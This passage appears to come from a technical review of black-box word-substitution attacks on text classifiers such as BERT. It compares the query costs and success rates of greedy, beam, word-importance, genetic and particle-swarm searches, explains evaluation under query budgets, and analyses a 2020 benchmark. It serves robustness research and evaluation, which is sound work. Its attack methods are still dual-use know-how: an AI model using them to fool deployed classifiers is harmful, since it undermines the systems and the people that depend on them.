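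A random order avoids the ranking queries but usually uses even more queries on unhelpful words. If the attack needs three particular words out of ten, a random order will reach the last of them at position 8.25 on average, after about 41 queries. A perfect ranking would reach it at position 3, for a total of 25 queries including the ranking. Trying the candidates for two words in the example also takes 10 queries, the same as the ranking, so UNK or DEL reduces the total if it lets the search skip more than two words. With fewer candidates per word, the search has to skip more words to make up for the ranking queries. If tight constraints leave one candidate for each word and one replacement is enough, greedy search needs W queries and WIR needs W + 1.

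WIR ranks the words once, before it replaces any of them. A word that hardly matters in the original text may matter a lot after the first replacement, as in Liu and colleagues' "cinema" example, but its low rank doesn't change. Greedy search, by contrast, checks every remaining word before each replacement. WIR also never skips a word that has candidates. In the invented example, if the words with candidates A, B and C rank highest, WIR replaces the first before it reaches the other two and fails just as greedy search does.

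### The genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of changed texts and repeatedly combines the better ones. The version that Yoo and colleagues tested follows *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. It uses a population of 60 and runs for at most 20 generations.

```
population = 60 texts, each made by mutating the original
repeat up to 20 times:
    best = the text in population with the highest score
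    if best fools the model: stop (success)
    next = [best]
    repeat 59 times:
        draw two parents from population, favouring high scores
        child = at each position, the word of one parent, chosen at random
        add mutate(child) to next
    population = next
stop (failure)

mutate(text):
    pick a random word, favouring words with many candidates
    score every valid replacement for it
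    return the text with the highest score
```

To mutate a text, the algorithm picks one word at random, scores all of its candidate replacements and keeps the best. A word with ten candidates is twice as likely to be picked as a word with five.

The algorithm then draws parents with a probability proportional to their scores. In the invented example, it would draw texts with A, B or C alone in the ratio 30 to 25 to 24, so the text with A has only a slight advantage and the other two are still drawn often. TextAttack instead converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax function, whose temperature setting controls how much the scores matter.

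Crossover combines the two parents. In TextAttack's code, each position is equally likely to take its word from either parent. If one parent contains B and the other contains C, the child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both, which would solve the invented example. Crossover can also undo a replacement, because the child may take the original word from a parent that never changed it. Greedy search, beam search and WIR have no such step.

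The algorithm copies the best text unchanged into the next generation, so the population's highest score never falls. Otherwise, a good text could disappear if the algorithm happened not to draw it as a parent, or if crossover split up its word replacements.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* also tested mutation alone, applying it repeatedly to a single text. On IMDB, this succeeded on 52% of inputs, compared with 97% for the full algorithm, and it changed more words. Using a population clearly helped, although part of the difference may be because a population of 60 can try many more texts.

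To create the first population in the 10-word example, the algorithm mutates the original 60 times and scores 5 candidates each time. That takes 300 queries, but only 50 different one-word changes exist, so it scores each one six times on average. Mutation always returns the best candidate for the word it picks, so the 60 members can include at most ten different texts, one for each word.

TextAttack can use more than 300 queries on this step. If none of a word's candidates raises the score, it tries another word, and it may go through the whole text before stopping. The cache can answer many of the repeated queries without running the model again, but counting them anyway makes the genetic algorithm appear to need more queries than it does.

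Each later generation mutates 59 children, which takes 59 × 5 = 295 queries if every mutation succeeds with the first word it tries. TextAttack also scores each child before mutating it, which raises the total to 354. The pseudocode checks for success only at the start of a generation, so the search still makes the rest of a generation's queries after it finds a successful text.

If each generation adds one replacement, the attack reaches three replacements after two generations and uses 300 + 2 × 354 = 1,008 queries. With luck, a child could reach three after one generation, with two replacements from its parents and a third from mutation, which would take 654 queries. In general, the attack takes O(gpT) queries, where g is the number of generations and p is the population size.

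Later generations also waste queries. High-scoring texts become parents more often, so the members of the population come to share most of their words. Two identical parents produce an identical child, and scoring it uses a query but provides no new information. Liu and colleagues say that population-based algorithms need an excessive number of queries to reach a high success rate.

Published settings are worth checking, because TextAttack's current reference gives two sets of defaults for a later version of the genetic algorithm. The function definition sets a population of 60 and 20 iterations, but the description directly below it lists a population of 20 and 50 iterations. The values in the function definition take effect.

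### Particle swarm optimization

PSO also keeps 60 texts for up to 20 rounds. It moves each text towards good texts it has already found, instead of combining pairs of parents.

PSO was originally designed for continuous spaces, such as a map. Each member of the population, called a particle, has a position and a velocity. Subtracting its position from that of a better point gives the direction to move. This doesn't work for words, because there is no useful way to subtract "stress" from "tension".

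Zang and colleagues therefore redefine position and velocity. A position is a whole text, with one dimension for each word. A velocity is a list of numbers, one per word, that controls how likely each word is to change when the particle moves. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) uses the same scheme with a different source of substitutes and describes the velocity as a vector of probabilities.

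```
swarm = 60 texts, each with one word of the original replaced
repeat up to 20 times:
    update each particle's own best text and the best text of the swarm
    if any particle fools the model: stop (success)
    for each particle:
        update its velocity
        with probability P_i: move towards its own best text
        with probability P_g: move towards the swarm's best text
        with probability P_m: mutate
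stop (failure)
```

When a particle moves towards a better text, it copies some of that text's words. The velocity v at each position determines the chance of copying, through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−v). A velocity of 0 gives a chance of 50%, and higher velocities give higher chances. The update rule for position d is

v_d ← ω v_d + (1 − ω) [ I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d) ]

Here x_d is the particle's current word, p_d is the word in its own best text, and g_d is the word in the swarm's best text. I compares two words and is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ. The inertia weight ω, which falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search, determines how much of the old velocity remains.

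Read literally, this rule seems to make it harder for a particle to move towards better texts. When the particle's word differs from both best texts, the velocity drifts towards −2 and the chance of copying falls to about 12%. The chance rises to about 88% when the word matches both, but copying then changes nothing.

TextAttack's code uses the opposite sign in the comparison. The correct sign depends on whether a move starts from the particle and copies words from the better text, or starts from the better text and copies words from the particle. Anyone who reimplements PSO should check that the particles move closer to the best texts.

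The maximum velocity also differs between sources. Zang and colleagues set it to 1, which keeps the chance of copying between 27% and 73%. TextAttack uses 3, which widens the range to between 5% and 95%, and attributes that value to the original paper, perhaps from a different version.

During the search, the probability of moving towards a particle's own best text (P_i) falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while the probability of moving towards the swarm's best text (P_g) rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The particles therefore explore separately at first and gather around the swarm's best text later. Like crossover, these moves can restore original words.

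Mutation introduces words that no particle has tried yet. Its probability is

P_m = max(0, 1 − 2 × share of words changed)

In a 10-word text, a particle with one changed word has an 80% chance of mutating, and one with three changed words has a 40% chance. A particle stops mutating once half its words have changed.

Most of PSO's queries go to mutation. In Yoo and colleagues' version, this step first scores every valid one-word change to the particle. TextAttack's code then takes the best candidate at each position and picks one of these at random, favouring larger gains. According to a comment in the code, the scoring step is the main reason the search is slow. Zang and colleagues describe mutation only as the random replacement of one word, which would suggest one query per particle.

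With 10 words and 5 candidates each, a scan covers up to 50 texts, so a swarm of 60 can score 3,000 in a single iteration, ten times as many as the genetic algorithm scores for its first population. Over g iterations with p particles, the search makes O(gpWT) queries. The factor of W, which the genetic algorithm lacks, comes from scanning every position instead of one.

The actual number is usually somewhat lower. If a particle has one changed word when it mutates, it has 45 possible changes left, and it mutates only 80% of the time. Mutation would therefore score about 2,160 texts in the first iteration and, with two changed words per particle, about 1,440 in the second. Adding 50 queries for the initial swarm and 60 per iteration for the moved particles gives roughly 3,800 queries for three replacements.

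Building the initial swarm takes few queries in TextAttack because all 60 particles share one scan of the original text. But the swarm contains many copies. In the invented example, the 60 particles hold only three different texts. A gains 0.20, B gains 0.15 and C gains 0.14, so about 24 particles are expected to have A, 18 to have B and 17 to have C.

Those 18 particles with B make success very likely in the next iteration, because each scan finds that adding C raises the score to 0.62. But the first scan already finds this, and the other 17 mostly repeat it. In the 10-word example, if every particle mutated without moving first, the swarm would score 2,700 texts, at most 405 of them distinct. Later, when the pull towards the swarm's best text is strongest, the particles become similar again and their scans overlap even more.

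LEAP, a later variant of PSO that TextAttack also includes, changes both the mutation and copying steps. Mutation always takes the best change found by the scan instead of picking one at random. LEAP also makes the copying probabilities of all the words add up to one, so a move copies about one word on average, while standard PSO with velocities near zero would copy about half of the words. The scan is the same size, so LEAP can save many queries only if it succeeds in fewer iterations.

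### How the costs change with length

The average Yelp review has 152 words, about 15 times as many as the example. The table still uses 5 candidates per word and three replacements. For the two population-based algorithms, it assumes that two rounds after the initial population are enough.

| Search algorithm | Query growth | 10 words | 152 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIR with UNK or DEL | O(WT) | 25 | 167 |
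| WIR with PWWS | O(WT) | 75 | 927 |
| Greedy | O(W²T) | 135 | 2,265 |
| Beam, width 4 | O(bW²T) | 390 | 6,780 |
| Genetic | O(gpT) | 1,008 | 1,008 |
| PSO | O(gpWT) | about 3,800 | about 89,400 |

Greedy search takes about 17 times as many queries on the longer text. This is far below quadratic growth because the number of replacements is the same in both columns and only the size of each pass grows. In practice, longer texts tend to need more replacements. If the attack had to change the same share of words in the review as in the short text, it would need 46 replacements. Greedy search would then take 29,785 queries, about 220 times as many as on the short text, while WIR with UNK or DEL would take 382.

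The genetic algorithm uses the same number of queries per generation however long the text is, because each mutation involves only one word. Beyond about 70 words, one generation uses fewer queries than one pass of greedy search. But the assumption of two generations becomes much less plausible in longer texts. Sixty random picks are almost certain to include any particular word in a 10-word text, but they include it only about a third of the time in a 152-word text, so the algorithm may need many more generations just to try the words that matter.

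## Measuring query cost and success under a budget

The counts in the previous section are for one successful attack on one text. An evaluation attacks hundreds of inputs and fails on some, so a paper's "average queries" depends on how failed attacks are counted.

### Averages with and without the failures

Yoo and colleagues average query counts over successful attacks only, whereas *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) averages them over all attacked inputs. Its method, Blockwise Bayesian Attack (BBA), fits a statistical model to the scores of the texts already tried and uses it to choose the next ones.

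Neither average shows what a successful attack costs once the failures are paid for. Suppose an evaluator attacks N inputs with success rate s, using q_s queries on the average success and q_f on the average failure. The sN successes take sN × q_s queries, and the (1 − s)N failures take (1 − s)N × q_f. Dividing the total by the number of successes gives

cost per success = q_s + q_f(1 − s)/s

The fraction (1 − s)/s is the number of failures per success. It is 4 at a success rate of 20% and 0.25 at 80%. The table uses invented values of q_s = 35 and q_f = 100.

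| Success rate | Average over successes | Average over all inputs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 35 | 87 | 435 |
| 0.8 | 35 | 48 | 60 |

Total queries per success also equals the average number of queries over all inputs divided by the success rate, so a reader can work it out from Lee and colleagues' results. Yoo and colleagues' results don't allow this because they leave out q_f. For example, greedy search against BERT on MR, with embedding candidates, averaged 35 queries on the 20.6% of inputs where it succeeded, but the results table doesn't show how many queries it used on the other 79.4%.

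Averaging queries over successful attacks alone can even rank the less efficient algorithm first. Suppose that A and B each attack 100 texts, and every failed attack uses 200 queries. Both succeed on the same 50 easy texts with 20 queries each, and B also succeeds on 30 harder texts with 200 queries each. A averages 20 queries per successful attack and B averages 87.5, so B appears to need more than four times as many. When queries from failed attacks are included, A uses 220 queries per success and B uses 137.5.

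Lee and colleagues' results for PWWS show how much the three figures can differ in a real run. The victim model was a BERT classifier trained on AG's News to sort short news items into four topics. PWWS succeeded on 57.1% of inputs and averaged 367 queries over all of them, so its total queries divided by its successes came to about 643. Lee and colleagues also report an average of 311 queries for 262 of the 267 successes, so the average over all successes must be close to that. The failures must then have averaged about 440 queries.

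Failed attacks sometimes probably account for most of the average query count. With HowNet candidates, BBA averaged 352 queries on IMDB reviews, and every attack succeeded. On AG's News, where the texts are about a sixth as long, it averaged 5,176 queries, and 29.2% of attacks failed.

The number of queries a failed attack uses also depends on when the evaluator stops the search. In the invented case with a 20% success rate, raising q_f from 100 to 1,000 without gaining any successes would raise the number of queries per success from 435 to 4,035. Evaluators therefore need to state the query limit next to any average that includes failures.

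### Success rate against query budget

*Target Model Agnostic Adversarial Attacks with Query Budgets on Language Understanding Models* (2021) argues that earlier attacks become impractical when the attacker has a query budget and needs texts that transfer between models. Realistic query limits vary by service, so a curve of success rate against budget lets readers find the success rate for the limit they face.

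An evaluator can usually build the whole curve from one run without a cap. For each input i, the evaluator records k_i, the position in the sequence of queries of the first valid text that flips the label. If the attack fails, k_i is infinite. The success rate at budget B is then

A(B) = (number of inputs with k_i ≤ B) / N

Suppose an attack succeeds on four of five inputs, at queries 12, 40, 90 and 300, and runs out of texts to try on the fifth after 450. A log of these counts gives the success rate at any budget of B queries per input. It also gives the number of queries used, because an input that the attack hasn't beaten by query B uses B queries, or fewer if the search ends earlier.

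| Budget per input | Success rate | Queries used on all five | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 202 | 101 |
| 100 | 60% | 342 | 114 |
| 500 | 80% | 892 | 223 |

Raising the budget from 100 to 500 queries produces one more successful attack and uses 550 more queries in total. The extra queries are probably worthwhile for a robustness test but not for adversarial training.

Yoo and colleagues plot such curves for budgets of up to 20,000 queries on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI, but they don't specify whether each curve comes from a single uncapped run. Lee and colleagues plot the cumulative distribution of the number of queries an attack needs, which is the same kind of curve.

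The log has to record the query at which an attack first succeeds, because some attacks keep going afterwards. Once BBA has flipped the label, it uses more queries to look for an adversarial text with fewer changed words. On AG's News, with WordNet candidates and BERT as the victim model, the full attack averaged 217 queries. Without the extra step, it averaged 124 and had the same success rate of 77.4%. Because that step runs only after a success, it adds about 120 queries per successful attack. A curve built from total queries would therefore make BBA look slower at flipping labels than it is.

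When an attack submits texts in batches, its query count doesn't show exactly which query succeeded. As of June 2025, the prediction function in TextAttack's code runs the victim model on every text in a list before it returns any results. If greedy search submits 50 texts and the third one flips the label, the attack has still used 50 queries. On a 152-word review with 5 candidates per word, the first pass alone contains 760 texts. An implementation that checked the label after each text could stop much earlier in the pass without being any better at choosing which texts to try.

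Programs may also differ in what they do when the budget runs out partway through a pass. In the 10-word example, greedy search's second pass covers queries 51 to 95, so a budget of 75 cuts it short. One program may score the 25 texts remaining in the budget and count a label flip among them as a success, while another may discard the whole pass. Logging the order and predicted label of every text lets the evaluator apply one rule to all the algorithms.

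### When one uncapped run is not enough

The uncapped run gives the right answer for budget B only if the algorithm would have made the same first B queries under that budget. Greedy search, beam search and WIR meet this condition as long as their settings stay fixed, because none of them uses the budget to decide what to try next.

A PSO run that is cut off early can differ from one planned for the smaller budget, because the probability of moving towards the swarm's best text rises from 0.2 to 0.8 over the planned search. If the rise is linear over 20 iterations, the probability has reached only 0.35 when a run is cut off after 5, and the particles are still mostly exploring separately. A run planned for 5 iterations would go through the whole schedule and make different queries from the start.

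The genetic algorithm has a similar problem with its population size. In the 10-word example, a population of 60 uses 300 queries before it combines any texts, so a budget of 300 allows only one-word changes. A population of 10 would use 50 queries on the first generation and 54 on each later one, leaving enough for four more generations. The uncapped run shows how the larger population performs when stopped early, but it doesn't show how well the best genetic search for 300 queries would perform.

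BBA divides each text into blocks of 40 words and allows each block as many queries as it has candidate replacements. With 5 candidates per word, that is 200 queries per block. The allowance doesn't depend on the total budget, so one uncapped run is enough to measure the published algorithm at any budget. But under a total budget of 200, BBA would never get past the first of the four blocks in a 152-word review. Anyone who knew the budget in advance would probably give each block about 50 queries instead.

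For algorithms like these, the evaluator should tune the settings for each budget on separate inputs, then rerun the attack with the cap enforced. Three or four budgets are usually enough to show whether the shortcut was misleading. Some label-only attacks, such as *TextHoaxer*, were designed for tight budgets and also need to be tuned and rerun this way.

### Inputs that both algorithms beat

Averaging the number of queries over each algorithm's successes compares different texts. The algorithm with the higher success rate usually succeeds on harder texts, which raise its average. Comparing only texts on which both algorithms succeed removes this mismatch, and Lee and colleagues report such a comparison for PWWS and BBA on AG's News. BERT classified about 469 of 500 texts correctly, and the breakdown below groups those texts by which attacks succeeded on them.

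| | PWWS succeeded | PWWS failed |
|---|---|---|
| BBA succeeded | 262 | 101 |
| BBA failed | 5 | about 101 |

On the 262 shared successes, PWWS averaged 311 queries and BBA averaged 154, so PWWS used about twice as many. Over all attacked inputs, the averages were 367 and 217, a ratio of 1.7. The averages for the remaining 207 texts therefore work out to about 438 and 297, a ratio of 1.5.

The shared texts are therefore a selected group, determined almost entirely by the weaker attack, PWWS. BBA succeeded on nearly every text that PWWS did, so the comparison mostly covers PWWS's successes. It leaves out the 101 other texts that BBA succeeded on, along with the queries PWWS used on them without success. In the invented case of A and B, the shared comparison would show a tie at 20 queries, although B succeeded on 30 more texts.

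The same selection affects other averages, such as the share of words changed. BBA changed 17.8% of the words in its own successful texts, and PWWS changed 18.3% in its own. On the texts where both succeeded, BBA changed 14.0% and PWWS changed 17.8%. BBA's advantage looked smaller in the first comparison because its average included texts on which PWWS failed.

The larger the overlap, the less the selection is likely to matter. Against BERT, the attacks shared 262 of the 368 texts that at least one of them beat, or 71%. Against an LSTM network, they shared 349 of 381, or 92%, and the averages for all inputs and for shared successes were closer together than they were against BERT.

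Yoo and colleagues compare text quality only on inputs that every algorithm attacked successfully. Adding algorithms makes this shared set smaller, so including one weak algorithm can change the figures for all the others. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing algorithms in pairs and publishing the four counts for each pair. The budget curve doesn't need to be restricted to shared successes because it counts failed attacks as failures.

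### What counts as a query

Software doesn't settle all of these choices. TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference* lists an infinite default query budget, so queries are unlimited unless the evaluator sets a limit. A reset before each input suggests the limit applies per input. The function that scores texts also reports whether the budget has ended the search.

By default, TextAttack caches up to 2^20 (about a million) of the victim model's results. Each result has a count, which TextAttack's *GoalFunctionResult class* defines as the number of model queries used. The reference doesn't specify whether this number includes texts answered from the cache. An evaluator can find out by scoring the same text twice and checking whether the count rises by one or two. The same test works for OpenAttack, another open-source library of text attacks. Running a search with a small budget will show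 where each library stops.

Putting a counter directly around the victim model is safer still. In *Number of times model was queried by black-box evasion attacks*, an online discussion about the attack toolkit ART, a maintainer explains that ART had no such counter and suggests adding one to the prediction function. The suggested code adds the number of inputs in each batch to the count, whereas counting function calls would record a batch of 32 texts as one query.

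A published query count should come with answers to the following:

- Do cached duplicates count? A text answered from the cache never reaches the victim model, so it isn't a query under the definition used here. In the earlier beam-search example with many duplicates, that makes 303 queries instead of 390. It is best to report both numbers and apply the budget to the smaller one, since any attacker can store earlier answers.
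- Do ranking queries count? In the 152-word example, leaving them out would reduce the total for WIR with UNK or DEL from 167 to 15.
- Does the query for the original text count? This hardly matters at 5,000 queries, but it does when greedy search averages 7, as it did in Yoo and colleagues' results for BERT on SNLI with embedding candidates.
- When does the search stop? TextAttack's genetic algorithm has an option, off by default, to give up when no candidate improves the score. It makes failures cheaper, but an average over successes may barely change. The maximum number of iterations matters for the same reason.
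- Does the search cover the whole text? TextAttack can restrict WIR to the first N words of a long input. This saves ranking queries, but it also makes the search space smaller, so the other algorithms need the same restriction.
- How many random seeds did the evaluator use? Greedy and beam search give the same result every time, as does WIR unless its order is random. The genetic algorithm and PSO don't, so they need several runs, with the spread reported. If an input counts as beaten when any of five runs succeeds, the attack should pay for every run up to the successful one.

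### Query counts and running time

Even a carefully defined query count leaves out much of the work. A rough formula for the running time of an attack is

time = queries × time per query + constraint checks × time per check + everything else

Suppose each query takes 10 milliseconds and each constraint check takes 5. An attack with 200 queries and 1,000 checks takes 7 seconds. An attack with 400 queries and 400 checks takes 6 seconds, although it uses twice as many queries.

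Constraint checks can outnumber queries, because every rejected text needs a check but no query. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints, greedy search made about two-thirds fewer queries on MR. But the attack still had to check the texts it rejected, now with a grammar checker as well, so its running time probably fell by much less and may even have risen.

Two of the three search spaces in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark use BERTScore to compare the changed text with the original. BERTScore runs a pretrained language network, and if that network is about as large as the victim model, each check takes roughly as long as a query.

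Population-based search adds its own checks. The genetic algorithm produces 59 children per generation and can retry crossover up to 20 times for each, so it can make up to 1,180 retries per generation without a query. TextAttack's *Attack API Reference* lists caches for transformations and constraints, each holding up to 2^15 (32,768) items by default, so the time for repeated checks also depends on the cache settings.

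An attack can also reduce its query count by moving work to another model. LSH, one of the attacks that Lee and colleagues compare with BBA, ranks words using attention models trained on other classification data. Training and running those models takes time but uses no queries to the victim model. The gradient ordering in WIR has a similar advantage.

Fitting the statistical model is the largest part of BBA's running time that a query count misses. In the basic method, each fit takes time proportional to the cube of the number of texts tried so far, so doubling that number makes the fit take eight times as long. BBA limits this time by optimizing one block at a time and fitting the model to a sample of earlier results. Lee and colleagues measured running time as well as queries, and BBA found adversarial texts faster than PWWS when attacking XLNet-large on Yelp. XLNet-large is a big language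 network whose predictions are slow, so each query BBA avoids saves a lot of time. Against a small LSTM, fitting would take up a larger share of the time, and the advantage could disappear.

Batching makes the time per query differ between algorithms. By default, TextAttack puts up to 32 texts in a batch. In the 10-word example, greedy search submits 50, 45 and 40 texts in its three passes, which take six batches. WIR submits its 10 ranking texts together and then three groups of 5, which take four batches. Greedy search uses 5.4 times as many queries (135 versus 25), but if every batch takes about the same time, its predictions take only 1.5 times as long.

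Someone attacking a service that charges per query can mostly ignore these differences. A developer attacking their own model should measure running time, using the same hardware, batch size and cache settings for every algorithm, and count constraint checks as well as queries.

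## What the 2020 benchmark of search algorithms found

In November 2020, Yoo and colleagues published a benchmark comparing ten search methods: greedy search, beam search with widths of 4 and 8, the five WIR orderings, the genetic algorithm and PSO. The main results come from attacks with no cap on queries. The query counts below are averages over successful attacks, so they exclude queries used in failed attacks.

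The victim models were an LSTM network and BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models. Each method attacked 1,000 test inputs from Yelp, 1,000 from SNLI and 500 from MR. The results cover BERT on all three data sets and the LSTM on Yelp and MR. These five pairs of model and data set, each with three search spaces, make 15 scenarios.

### One threshold for three search spaces

| Search space | Source of candidates | Similarity constraints |
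|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Nearest neighbours among counter-fitted GloVe vectors | Cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words, and a BERTScore of at least 0.9 |
| HowNet | Words with the same sememes | BERTScore of at least 0.9 |
| WordNet | Listed synonyms | Angular similarity of at least 0.9 between sentence encodings |

In all three spaces, a replacement must have the same part of speech as the original word, stop words stay as they are, and no word changes twice.

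Yoo and colleagues set every threshold to 0.9 because Morris and colleagues had found that high thresholds preserve meaning better. But how strict 0.9 is depends on the similarity measure. For word vectors, it matches the setting that Morris and colleagues chose after their surveys. For sentence encodings compared by angle, it corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.95, which is looser than their 0.98. Even loosely related English sentences often score above 0.8 on BERTScore unless the user rescales the results, so a threshold of 0.9 may reject little.

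Only the GloVe space requires a minimum similarity between a word and its replacement. Yoo and colleagues did not apply this requirement to the other two spaces because some candidates there may have no word vector, and because they assumed a curated dictionary offers similar words anyway. That assumption is doubtful for HowNet, which offers "ham" as a replacement for "pie".

### Greedy search, beam search and PSO

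These are the results against BERT on MR and Yelp. Each cell gives the success rate in percent, followed by the average number of queries per success.

| Method | MR, GloVe | MR, WordNet | MR, HowNet | Yelp, GloVe | Yelp, WordNet | Yelp, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIR, random | 17.6 / 12 | 53.4 / 24 | 48.8 / 49 | 29.9 / 61 | 53.9 / 118 | 72.3 / 279 |
| WIR, gradient | 19.8 / 14 | 53.4 / 24 | 56.6 / 46 | 33.2 / 55 | 53.7 / 94 | 77.6 / 189 |
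| WIR, UNK | 17.8 / 28 | 55.6 / 40 | 53.6 / 58 | 33.2 / 187 | 55.3 / 232 | 92.3 / 344 |
| WIR, DEL | 17.0 / 29 | 54.0 / 40 | 53.6 / 59 | 33.7 / 189 | 54.3 / 238 | 91.9 / 364 |
| WIR, PWWS | 21.0 / 41 | 58.2 / 71 | 73.6 / 205 | 35.3 / 259 | 58.2 / 395 | 95.1 / 1,300 |
| Greedy | 20.6 / 35 | 59.4 / 69 | 78.6 / 214 | 39.5 / 810 | 63.2 / 1,480 | 93.2 / 3,668 |
| Beam, width 4 | 21.4 / 95 | 64.6 / 170 | 80.6 / 392 | 42.0 / 2,857 | 65.9 / 5,033 | 95.0 / 10,766 |
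| Beam, width 8 | 21.8 / 175 | 65.8 / 303 | 81.2 / 632 | 42.7 / 5,546 | 67.3 / 9,674 | 95.6 / 19,810 |
| Genetic | 21.8 / 516 | 65.6 / 1,063 | 80.0 / 1,670 | 37.6 / 5,098 | 62.1 / 8,257 | 89.3 / 11,015 |
| PSO | 21.8 / 2,413 | 65.4 / 2,078 | 82.4 / 2,039 | 47.2 / 20,279 | 74.9 / 28,971 | 96.6 / 62,346 |

On MR with GloVe candidates, greedy search succeeded on 103 of 500 inputs (20.6%) and PSO on 109 (21.8%). PSO used about 69 times as many queries per success.

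PSO beat greedy search in all 15 scenarios, but usually by a small margin. Its lead ranged from 0.3 to 11.7 points, with a median of 2.3. Beam search with width 8 beat greedy search by 0.2 to 6.4 points, with a median of 2.1.

Yoo and colleagues report that PSO's success rate was on average 1.2 percentage points higher than that of beam search with width 8. Nearly all of this gap comes from the long Yelp texts, where PSO led by an average of 2.8 points. On MR and SNLI, it led by 0.1. They also report that PSO needed 6.3 times as many queries on average, excluding one scenario where the ratio was about 70. The median ratio is 3.7.

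The results for the two beam widths suggest that PSO's lead on Yelp doesn't come simply from using more queries. With GloVe candidates, widening the beam from 4 to 8 nearly doubled the queries and gained 0.7 points. If every further doubling gained as much, beam search would need more than six to close the 4.5-point gap with PSO, and would use far more queries than PSO did. Unlike beam search, PSO can restore original words, which may matter more when a text has many words to combine.

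No other algorithm was more successful than the better of beam search and PSO in any case. Yoo and colleagues claim that these were always the top two, but with WordNet candidates, the genetic algorithm slightly outperformed PSO against BERT on both MR and SNLI.

In the smallest search space, a better algorithm could hardly raise the success rate. Against BERT on SNLI with GloVe candidates, greedy search averaged 7 queries per success, so the texts it attacked successfully can have offered only about half a dozen valid one-word changes. Greedy search had a success rate of 19.8%, while PSO and both beam widths reached 20.1%. They had probably succeeded on nearly every input that had an adversarial example. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) also found that optimization-based methods brought no improvement in a constrained setup.

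On MR, switching from GloVe candidates to the larger HowNet space raised greedy search's queries per success against BERT from 35 to 214 but lowered PSO's from 2,413 to 2,039. Against the LSTM, PSO's count fell by half, from 1,592 to 795. A larger space contains more adversarial examples, so PSO probably finds one in an earlier iteration.

### How far word importance ranking fell behind

The WIR orderings that use fewer queries reduce attack success more than switching from PSO to greedy search would. UNK's success rate was 0.8 to 28.8 percentage points below PSO's, with a median gap of 4.6. The largest gap was on MR with HowNet candidates, where UNK fooled BERT on 53.6% of inputs and PSO fooled it on 82.4%, a difference of 144 texts out of 500.

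That scenario is unusual. On the same texts and in the same search space, UNK trailed by only 8 points against the LSTM. Against BERT, switching from WordNet to HowNet raised greedy search from 59.4% to 78.6% but lowered UNK from 55.6% to 53.6%. The 28.8-point gap therefore shows how badly a fixed ordering can perform, but it is a poor guide to its usual performance.

WIR loses some success even when queries are unlimited and it can eventually reach every word. Each replacement stays in the text whether or not it helped, and the sentence-level constraint limits how far the whole text may move from the original. Replacing unhelpful words early probably uses up much of that limit, leaving fewer valid replacements for the helpful words. PWWS, which tries the candidates first, recovered most of the lost success in this scenario, with a success rate of 73.6%.

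The published WIR pseudocode has a flaw that ends the search at the first word without candidates, but this probably did not affect these results. In the GloVe space on SNLI, most words have no valid candidate, so a search that stopped at the first such word would nearly always fail. UNK succeeded on 19.3% of inputs, close to greedy search's 19.8%.

In some scenarios, WIR succeeds almost as often as searches that use far more queries. On Yelp with HowNet candidates, UNK ordering had a 92.3% success rate against BERT with 344 queries per success, while PSO had 96.6% with 62,346. Every WIR ordering except random always achieved more than 60% of the success rate of beam and population-based search. Yoo and colleagues make this claim for WIR as a whole, but random ordering achieved only 59% of PSO's rate on MR with HowNet.

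### The search space mattered more than the algorithm

Greedy search's results can vary a lot between search spaces. The last column of the table shows PSO's largest gain over greedy search in any single search space.

| Victim and data | Greedy, GloVe | Greedy, WordNet | Greedy, HowNet | Largest gain from PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MR | 20.6 | 59.4 | 78.6 | 6.0 |
| BERT, Yelp | 39.5 | 63.2 | 93.2 | 11.7 |
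| BERT, SNLI | 19.8 | 49.6 | 87.3 | 2.3 |
| LSTM, MR | 38.4 | 74.2 | 87.6 | 2.4 |
| LSTM, Yelp | 53.0 | 80.0 | 98.2 | 4.4 |

Against BERT on MR, the same algorithm rose 58 points, from 20.6% to 78.6%. The smallest difference between any two spaces, for any victim model and data set, was 13.4 points, which is still more than PSO's largest lead over greedy search, 11.7 points. Even WIR in random order did better with WordNet candidates than PSO did with GloVe candidates for all five pairs of victim model and data set.

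The HowNet space has looser constraints as well as longer lists of candidates, so more of its successes may have changed the meaning of the text. Yoo and colleagues write that a larger search space corresponds to a looser definition of a valid adversarial example. The 58 points therefore do not mean that HowNet makes a better attack.

Earlier published comparisons had implied that search had a larger effect. Zang and colleagues held the search space fixed and found that PSO beat their greedy baseline by 9.9 to 31.1 percentage points in attacks on BERT, averaging 17. Their baseline orders words by saliency, as PWWS does, so its closest match in the benchmark is WIR with PWWS. The next table compares PSO's lead in attacks on BERT in the two papers, in percentage points. For short film reviews, the earlier paper used SST-2 and the benchmark used MR.

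| Task and candidates | Zang and colleagues, over saliency-based greedy | Yoo and colleagues, over PWWS | Yoo and colleagues, over full greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, WordNet | 16.3 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Short film reviews, HowNet | 16.4 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| SNLI, WordNet | 9.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| SNLI, HowNet | 12.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

In the benchmark, PSO's lead over PWWS was about half as large as Zang and colleagues had reported on film reviews, and less than a third as large on SNLI. On film reviews with HowNet candidates, PSO's lead over full greedy search was less than half its lead over PWWS. The constraints also differed. Zang and colleagues had no sentence-similarity threshold and discarded any text with more than 25% of its words changed, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from the constraints.

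So search mattered less than published comparisons implied, in the sense that an evaluator who already runs full greedy search usually gains only a few points of success by switching to the best algorithm in the benchmark. If a new attack beats an old one by 20 or 30 points, the more likely reasons are different candidates, looser constraints or a baseline that replaces words in a fixed order. The choice of algorithm still changed success by more than ten points on some Yelp scenarios, and it changed the number of queries by a factor of several hundred.

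### What each extra point of success costs

Long reviews show the tradeoff best, because the algorithms differ there in both success and cost. Against BERT on Yelp with GloVe candidates, moving up through four of the methods gives these steps:

| Change of method | Extra success (points) | Extra queries per success | Extra queries per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
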